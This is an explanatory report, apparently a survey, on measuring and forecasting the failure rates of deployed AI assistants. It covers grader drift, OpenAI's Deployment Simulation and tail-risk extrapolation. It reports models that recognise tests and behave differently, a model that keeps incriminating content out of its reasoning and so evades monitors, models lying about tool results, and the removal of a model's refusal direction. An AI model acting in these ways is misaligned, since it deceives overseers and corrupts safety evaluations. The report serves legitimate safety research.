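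The correction is much more useful when the behaviour is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. The classifier caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If it flagged less than 3.2% of a larger collection, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. Under a similar rule, the assistant's estimated failure rate would be zero whenever the grader's flag rate fell slightly below 0.1%. The provider's experts would also need about 700 days of random sampling to find 70 real failures to test the grader on. Testers can write failures instead, but then the measured sensitivity applies only to the failures they thought of.

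Real graders can miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions, and estimated that it caught about one in five of the failure patterns. The grader flagged nothing in the main batch of conversations. The correction is useless in that case, because a flag rate of zero could mean that there were no failures or that there were many the grader can't recognise.

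### When the grader changes

A grader is often a commercial model behind an API, so its provider can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a changed grader from a changed product. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The grader then scores the anchors again at regular intervals, and a betting monitor like those in the last section tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. The anchors never change, so only a change in the grader can widen or narrow the gap.

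Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five ordinary items. When the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more generously, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. It missed the change in the other ten runs but never attributed it to the product. A harsher scoring prompt was a more demanding test, because a worse product would also lower scores. With the widest allowance for a late anchor alarm, the method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the answers. The product had also become worse in half of those 120 runs, but Li's rule is designed to attribute the change to the grader when both alarms go off close together. The provider would therefore have to repair the grader before finding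 out whether the product had changed too. An ordinary significance test repeated on a moving window, which is a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on the answers in which nothing had changed.

Li's changes moved average scores by several hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, but the assistant's provider has to notice a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate. Among 200 good anchors, the grader would wrongly flag an average of 0.2 before the change and 0.4 after, so the anchors usually wouldn't reveal the change. A set of 20,000 would contain about 20 false flags before and 40 after. The experts could label that many in 20 days, and the set would be reusable.

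Even a large set of anchors can't show how the grader handles new kinds of input. Suppose the grader often mistakes discussions of a new weight-loss drug for dangerous advice. If the drug reached the market after the anchors were chosen, the false positive rate on real traffic could double while the anchor scores stayed the same. A new version of the assistant that writes in a different style can have the same effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one model's calibration for another assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both. A provider that reused its calibration for each new version would be making that assumption every two weeks.

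One remedy is for people to keep relabelling samples of the output. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a grader that decides which machine-written explanations of recommendations users see. Each week people relabel about 300 explanations, some that the grader approved and some that it rejected, with extra weight on newer items in the catalogue. They compare the grader's verdicts with the majority verdict, and use the raters' disagreement with one another to set the standard the grader has to meet. They also review cases by hand, because a grader can follow its written criteria and still miss a new kind of problem that the criteria omit.

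### Combining a few true labels with many machine labels

A provider can avoid assuming that the grader's errors stay constant if it keeps collecting some true labels alongside the machine labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build a monitor on this idea. In each period they estimate the risk as

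η × (average machine-labelled loss on the unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × machine-labelled loss) on the labelled cases

The first term uses the many machine labels. The second uses the few true labels to measure the error in the machine labels and subtracts it. η sets how heavily the estimate relies on the machine labels, and Zhang and colleagues choose it from past data. The estimate is then correct on average, however bad the grader is. They feed this estimate into the monitor designed by Podkopaev and Ramdas, whose limit on false alarms still holds.

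In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. Its permitted false alarm rate was 25%. In the first test, images gradually became noisier, and a classifier's risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. In the second, a small language model began to receive questions too hard for it, and its risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with both kinds of label and 530 with true labels alone. Better graders shortened the average time to alarm, from 509 steps with the weakest one tested to 450 with GPT-4.1.

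These gains are modest, and there is reason not to expect larger ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that with unlimited machine labels, the provider needs 1 − ρ² times as many true labels as before for the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between the true and machine labels. They prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, machine labels can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones.

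For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the grader's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are real. For the assistant that is 0.9 × 0.083, or about 0.07, so the grader would reduce the number of true labels needed by about 7%. To halve that number, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 good conversation in 14,000. Its verdicts are right 99.9% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. Even the 7% reduction may disappear when the grader is used in a monitor. Zhang and colleagues point out that relying on machine labels widens the range of possible estimates, which slows the alarm unless the gain in precision is large enough to make up for it.

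This method's guarantee holds even if the grader drifts. If the grader's false positive rate doubled, the second term would, on average, subtract the extra false flags. But the true labels have to come from a random sample of the same period's traffic. A change in who reports problems, or in which users let reviewers read their conversations, would make the sample unrepresentative. If labels arrive late, the provider can wait for them before making its estimate, which keeps the guarantee but delays the alarm. Or it can correct today's flags with last month's labels, which again assumes that the grader's errors haven't changed.

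### Using the model's own uncertainty

Some systems receive no true labels while they run. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that adjust their own parameters to each batch of unlabelled inputs. This practice, called test-time adaptation, can keep a model accurate as its inputs change, but it can also ruin the model. As a proxy for the missing labels, the paper's monitor uses the model's uncertainty, which is available immediately and is defined as one minus the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer.

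Schirmer and colleagues start with 1,000 labelled examples from before release and choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as uncertain. Every error is either an uncertain answer or a confident one, so

error rate = uncertain − uncertain but right + confident but wrong

where each term is a share of all answers. After release, the monitor can observe only the first share. It replaces the second with its value before release and drops the third, which gives a lower bound:

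error rate ≥ uncertain now − uncertain but right before release

If 8% of answers were uncertain but right before release, and 30% are uncertain now, then at least 22% are now wrong. This bound holds if the share of answers that are uncertain but right has not grown by more than the share that are now confident but wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the bound, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the tolerated error rate. Adaptation can change how uncertain a model is in general, so the monitor resets the cut-off for each new version, using the same 1,000 examples.

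With heavy noise added to the images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It did not go off when nothing had changed, or on satellite images from later years, where errors rose but stayed within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also deliberately set the learning rate too high, which made the model collapse until it gave every image the same label. The monitor detected this collapse even though it relied on the broken model's outputs. The monitor failed with methods that adapt only the model's last layer, because the model's uncertainty then varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A different proxy based on an image's distance from the typical member of its class worked better.

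Drift can cause the monitor to raise false alarms or miss real errors. If unfamiliar inputs make the model less confident while its answers remain correct, the assumption fails and the alarm may be false. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the assumption still holds, because those errors only add slack to the inequality. The limit on false alarms still applies, but the bound falls far below the true error rate and the alarm may never go off. The assumption held in nearly all of the experiments, but checking it requires the true labels, which the method is designed to work without.

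Zhang and colleagues ran this monitor in their test with gradually noisier images, and it raised no alarm in the period they studied. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because their classifier did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues had already reported that their way of setting the cut-off suits adapting models better. A more basic obstacle for the assistant is that the experiments on classification errors allowed for a rise of five percentage points in the error rate, 500 times the assistant's whole failure rate. A chat model can also assign high probability to its next word while giving advice that would hurt somebody.

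### When labels arrive months later

Solozobov proposes to measure how far the evidence has decayed while everyone waits for labels. The sufficiency score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is the share of decisions with confirmed outcomes, and F falls exponentially as the latest confirmed labels age. R is how reliable the system's decisions still are, and P is how well the older evidence represents current cases. The factor A reduces the whole score if C or R falls below a minimum. Solozobov chose the weights for fraud detection. A score below 0.5 means the evidence no longer meets the minimum standard.

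C and F come from the records, but R and P need proxies during the blind period. Solozobov lists seven kinds:

- shifts in the system's scores
- shifts in its inputs
- the model's uncertainty
- disagreement between models
- operational signals such as complaints and staff overrides
- extrapolation from the labels that arrive first
- approximate labels from other sources

Extrapolation from early reports, the obvious way to estimate late harms, has the same weakness as the grader's correction. It assumes that a rate measured in the past still holds. Suppose a fifth of complaints usually arrive in the first week, so 100 complaints in that week suggest 500 in total. If a new reporting button makes two fifths arrive in the first week, that week's count rises to 200 and the forecast doubles to 1,000, even though the harm hasn't changed.

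Solozobov tested the first three proxies on about 590,000 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies detected every change in the inputs, whether or not something else changed too, but never detected a change in only the relation between inputs and fraud. A better proxy of this kind would not have helped, because the system's inputs, scores and confidence all stay the same in that case. The assistant would face this problem if doctors discovered that two common drugs are dangerous together. Users would ask the same questions and get the same answers, but advice that had been acceptable would now be a failure.

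After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.418 with no drift and 0.242 with this hidden kind. Both are below the minimum, so under these settings the evidence expired within two months even when nothing had gone wrong. Solozobov says nobody can confirm the loss of reliability behind the lower score until the labels arrive. An operator watching only the proxies would therefore not know which situation applied. The score measures the state of the evidence, not the risk, and carries no guarantee about false alarms. Its exact values depend on the chosen weights and on a deliberately simple fraud model.

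### How much expert labelling remains

The provider's experts would find far more failures by reading flagged conversations. In a day's 10 million conversations, the grader flags about 10,900, of which 900 are real failures. Experts who read 1,000 randomly chosen flags would find about 83 failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random sample of 1,000 from all conversations. The provider can then estimate how many failures the grader caught by multiplying the number of flags by the share the experts confirm, without knowing the false positive rate. If that rate doubled, the grader would flag about 20,900 conversations and the experts would confirm 4.3% of them, which still gives about 900 failures. If the failure rate doubled instead, the experts would confirm about 153 of the 1,000, and the provider would know within a day.

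At a sensitivity of 90%, the grader misses 100 failures a day among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 100,000. Experts who read 1,000 unflagged conversations a day would find one every 100 days. To show with 95% confidence that missed failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. Without a grader, they would have to read almost exactly as many conversations to show the same for all failures. The grader makes it much faster to detect a rise in the failures it catches, but it barely reduces the number of labels needed to measure the ones it misses.

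A new kind of failure is likely to fall into the second group, as sycophancy did when OpenAI had no test for it. If the experts split each day evenly between flagged and unflagged conversations, they will have read 7,000 unflagged ones by the time the provider replaces the version. If they find no failures in those 7,000, the provider can rule out only missed-failure rates above about 4 in 10,000, which is four times the rate it will tolerate for all failures combined.

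## Forecasting the failure rates of a new version

That limit of about 4 in 10,000 comes from a shortcut known as the rule of three. Suppose a system fails at rate f and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the invented assistant's tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, this requires the 30,000 labels mentioned above. Producing these labels takes 30 days, but the version lasts only 14 days.

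The test is also hard to pass, even for an assistant that is much safer than required. An assistant that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would complete 30,000 conversations without a failure only 5% of the time. One with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time, and a single failure raises the number of labels needed to about 47,000.

### Test miles and software updates

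The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do at least as well, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years, a figure Smith (2018) quotes in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Kalra and Paddock (2016), who made the calculation in *Driving to Safety*, found that clear evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone was not a practical way to get it.

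The company would update its cars' software during those 12.5 years. The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same failure rate, so strictly speaking the count of miles restarts with each update. If the company updated its cars every two weeks, the fleet would drive about 840,000 miles on each version. If nobody died in that distance, the company could rule out only fatality rates more than about 330 times the human rate.

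Discarding all the old evidence is often too strict, though. Suppose an update affects only questions about medication, which make up 1% of conversations, and the provider can verify that everything else still runs on the same model with the same settings. The old labels for the other 99% remain valid as long as people keep asking similar things. The changed part adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate if its own failure rate is below 1 in 100. Finding no failures in 300 labeled medication conversations would show that its rate is that low, and the experts could label that many in a morning.

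Retraining offers no such boundary, because new weights can alter every reply. The provider would then have to assume that failure rates seldom change much between versions. If it knew that a rate never more than tripled, it could multiply the old bound by three and use the result for the new version. The best public evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the largest change was 5.6-fold. But between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content rose almost 18-fold, from close to zero. Multiplying by 18 would make most old bounds too loose to be useful, and the method can't cover new kinds of failure because they have no earlier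 rate.

### Simulating a deployment before release

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, collect evidence on the new version before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, Y, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
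2. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Graders with fixed instructions count how often each listed misbehaviour occurs. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders assess real conversations with X, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

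Conventional safety tests use prompts written or selected to be difficult. They show how a model responds to such prompts, but give little idea of how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on its hard prompts are not representative of average traffic. Deployment Simulation uses ordinary conversations in their ordinary proportions, so its failure rate can be used directly as an estimate of f_t.

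Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. Eleven of the 20 misbehaviours concern content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as lying about what a tool returned. The team made its forecasts for three earlier models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, the ones that count, on 20 April. This was after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

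The main result is that the simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI uses in launch decisions, is a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three model changes, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

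The percentages overstate the gap between the simulation and Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change and the team counted that as wrong. Without those cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. Small changes matter less to a launch decision, though, and the simulation had the advantage of covering behaviours for which nobody had built a test. Over all 20 behaviours, it predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

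The simulation also gave usable estimates of the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. In a retrospective test, the automated audit detected "calculator hacking", a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI could therefore have learned of the behaviour before release. This is weak evidence that the audit would find the next new misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new one the team knew of in that period.

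If the assistant's provider simulated 200,000 replies in this way, about 20 would be failures at the tolerated rate, and about 40 if that rate doubled. Its grader would flag most of these failures, along with about 200 acceptable replies, and the experts could check all the flags in a morning. The provider would have a fair chance of noticing a doubling before release, but only in failures the grader can recognise.

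### Where the simulation failed

A forecast is worth paying for only if it beats a free one. The obvious free forecast is that nothing will change. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the actual count of K misbehaviours in N replies:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a better (lower) score than simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether the simulation was better overall found no evidence that it was (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had looked more favourable, partly because of a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues corrected the error and reported every stage.

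The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
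| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it tripled instead. That forecast was 21 times too low, while using the old rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low.

The simulation did better than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the large changes, which a provider most needs to foresee, but a provider learns only after release which behaviours changed that much. It could rely on the simulation whenever the simulation predicts a large change. That rule differs from the one tested, however, and the provider would still have used the bad forecast for calculator hacking.

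To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to prompts from its own period with its replies to prompts from GPT-5.2's period, to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. The largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected it. This is encouraging, but the improvement remains a projection until forecasts for later models confirm it.

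The old version's failure rate can also change over time. For the median behaviour, rates varied more within a single model's life than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

The method can't measure rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at 1 in 200,000 messages. If the assistant failed catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, its users would encounter a failure every day on average, but a simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. The audit for new behaviours has a higher threshold. Williams and colleagues assume that it finds anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. For a behaviour to be nearly certain to occur ten times, its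 expected count must be about 20, which is a rate of 1 in 35,000 conversations.

The forecasts also apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The main study covered the "Thinking" models in ChatGPT and used conversations only from people who let OpenAI train on their data. It excluded business accounts, programmers who use the API, the coding product Codex, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions. It simulated one reply at a time, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. The same graders were used to produce the forecast and to check it, so any failure they cannot recognise would be missing from both.

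Agents are harder to simulate than chat, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had only the basic setup, its sessions fooled a judge model 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, they fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. This shows that the sessions looked real to one judge, but not that the resulting failure rates are accurate.

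Outsiders can attempt rougher forecasts with public data. The team tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour.

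### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Realistic conversations help with another source of error. Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the test cases, fails at rate f_s when it suspects one, and fails at rate f_u when it does not. The test then measures

measured rate = a × f_s + (1 − a) × f_u

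If a model fails on 1% of the prompts it treats as real use and on none of those it treats as tests, its measured failure rate depends on how often it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of them, the measured rate is 0.4%. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise without correcting its bias. If the model recognised every test, a million trials without a failure would be no evidence about its behaviour with real users, even though the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures per million.

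OpenAI reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. If that model never failed when it suspected a test, its measured failure rate would have dropped by 19% with no change in its behaviour towards real users. A new version can therefore have a lower measured failure rate than the previous one only because it recognises tests more often.

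Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. When asked whether a conversation was a test, a separate copy of the model classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests. Giveaways such as exam-style questions were the main reason it recognised the conventional tests. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so they also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how others would grade or monitor it. These signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) and 76% of tests for reward hacking.

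Simulation therefore seems to remove most of this error for ordinary chat, but searching the written reasoning works only if the model writes down what it suspects. OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show. Transformer reported that Apollo, an outside tester, said low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests did "not provide substantial evidence" either way, given Astra's higher evaluation awareness.

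### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

For failures too rare to appear in any simulation, two methods use the fact that a model's replies are partly random. Let p(x) be the probability that the reply to a prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over all the prompts users send. A test that draws one reply per prompt records only a failure or a success, but p(x) distinguishes a prompt that fails once in a thousand tries from one that never fails.

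Jones and colleagues use the highest values of p(x) in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment. They convert each one to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x))

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

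ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n prompts should lie near the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back gives the forecast for the worst prompt, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks −ln p_n by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts succeeds once in a million tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Then −ln p_n has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it falls to 1.8 for the worst of 10 million prompts, which is one day's traffic for the assistant. That prompt would succeed 16% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 test prompts.

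The forecast in this example is also sensitive to the worst prompt's success rate. It would be 7% if the worst of the 1,000 prompts succeeded once in 20,000 tries instead, and 29% if it succeeded once in 5,000. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all requesting information about the substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 50-fold, compared with about 250-fold for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind, and the simpler method produced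 them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team generated at least 100 full replies per prompt and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for risks other than misuse. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast the highest probability that any of them would lead the model to choose an undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a power-seeking one. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

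The worst prompt is not the whole risk. The earlier formula for repeated attempts extends to n conversations with different prompts, where the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × (1 − p(x_2)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

If each of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations had a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophic reply, there would be a 63% chance of at least one every day, even though no single prompt looked dangerous. Jones and colleagues forecast this quantity too, with an average error of about 20-fold. A provider would hesitate to include such an imprecise number in R_t, but could still use it to distinguish a risk that may appear within a day from one that may take years. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a running measure of how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour.

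### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The provider needs p(x) to use any of this, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. This involves generating replies with an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

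To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that corresponds to refusing, and partly remove it. They then draw k replies y_1, …, y_k to the prompt from this unsafe copy. A judge marks each reply h = 1 if it is harmful and h = 0 if not. The estimate is

p(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(y_i) × P(y_i | x) / Q(y_i | x)

where P is the probability that the original model would have written that reply and Q is the probability that the unsafe copy would. Suppose the unsafe copy gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the expected number of harmful replies would have been 0.05.

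The estimate is right on average for any unsafe copy that could produce everything the original could. But if the two models differ too much, a few replies with very large weights dominate the sum and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original, or switch to the original after the first few words, and search for the mixture that gives the steadiest estimates.

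Researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each and always chose its likeliest next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling generally matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and needed about 500 to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often models produced flattery and invented facts, on smaller sets of harmless questions.

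Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise value of p(x) for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the subject.

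Averaging over many phrasings of a request helps to forecast failure rates. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rephrased requests to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of danger, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rephrased requests at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups, and predicting failures on requests from new users would be a harder test.

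The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors of a closed model can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. It helps only with failures that are unlikely replies to a known prompt. If the assistant fails every time on an unusual question that only one user in 10 million asks, drawing more replies to other questions won't reveal the failure.

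### What the forecasts assume about users, attackers and tools

All these methods use past or invented prompts in place of future ones. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled, and list factors that could make those conversations unrepresentative, including world events, the season, new products and new tools.

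For the GPT-5 series, this assumption caused less error than one might expect, since changes in users' prompts threw the forecasts off by a factor of 2.5 at most. But those were modest updates to a familiar product, and the team warns against expecting the same after a large jump in what a model can do. Suppose the assistant's next version can read medical scans. Users send scans in 2% of conversations, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 of those. That adds 0.4 failures per 10,000 conversations, a 40% rise from the old rate of 1. None of the added failures would appear in a simulation based on old conversations, because users couldn't send scans then.

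Attackers break the assumption on purpose. Real attackers adapt, but Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't. Angell and colleagues' test of reworded requests gives some idea of how much adapting helps. They took 100 harmful requests and sampled 100 replies to each from Llama-3.1-8B. In the original wording, 11% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply, compared with 61% in the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. Trying 25 phrasings takes no skill, and an attacker who does so is much more likely to get a harmful reply than the average prompt would suggest.

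A provider can account for such surprises by adding a margin based on how wrong its past forecasts were. Measuring those errors is slow. Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from the second and third weeks after release, but the invented assistant's provider would have replaced its version by the end of the second week. The margin could also be very wide. To allow for another error like the one for calculator hacking, the provider would have to hold back any version with a forecast above 1 in 210,000, which is below the smallest rate the simulation can measure.

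## Turning failure rates into estimates of harm

Even with a perfect forecast of the failure rate, a provider would still need to know the probability that a failure does harm and the average severity of that harm. The main quantitative approach uses expert judgement to estimate these, and ties the estimates to benchmark scores so that they can be updated for each new model. A newer proposal tries to infer risk from the system's behaviour. In practice, the best-documented assessments of catastrophic risk still reach qualitative conclusions.

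### Building a harm estimate from expert judgement

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research group SaferAI, sets out the expert approach in six steps. SaferAI developed the method using cyberattacks, where AI already raises the risk and losses are measured in dollars.

To choose scenarios, analysts first classify attacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations for cyber. They keep a small set that is plausible and common in the historical record, and add a few novel elements for variety. They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They calculate the success probability by multiplying the probabilities of smaller steps that all have to work. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark,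 but a long chain of them leaves out routes nobody thought of, and two experts may picture different routes while estimating the same step.

The third step is to estimate the baseline risk without AI from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. To test the review, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot three errors of that size.

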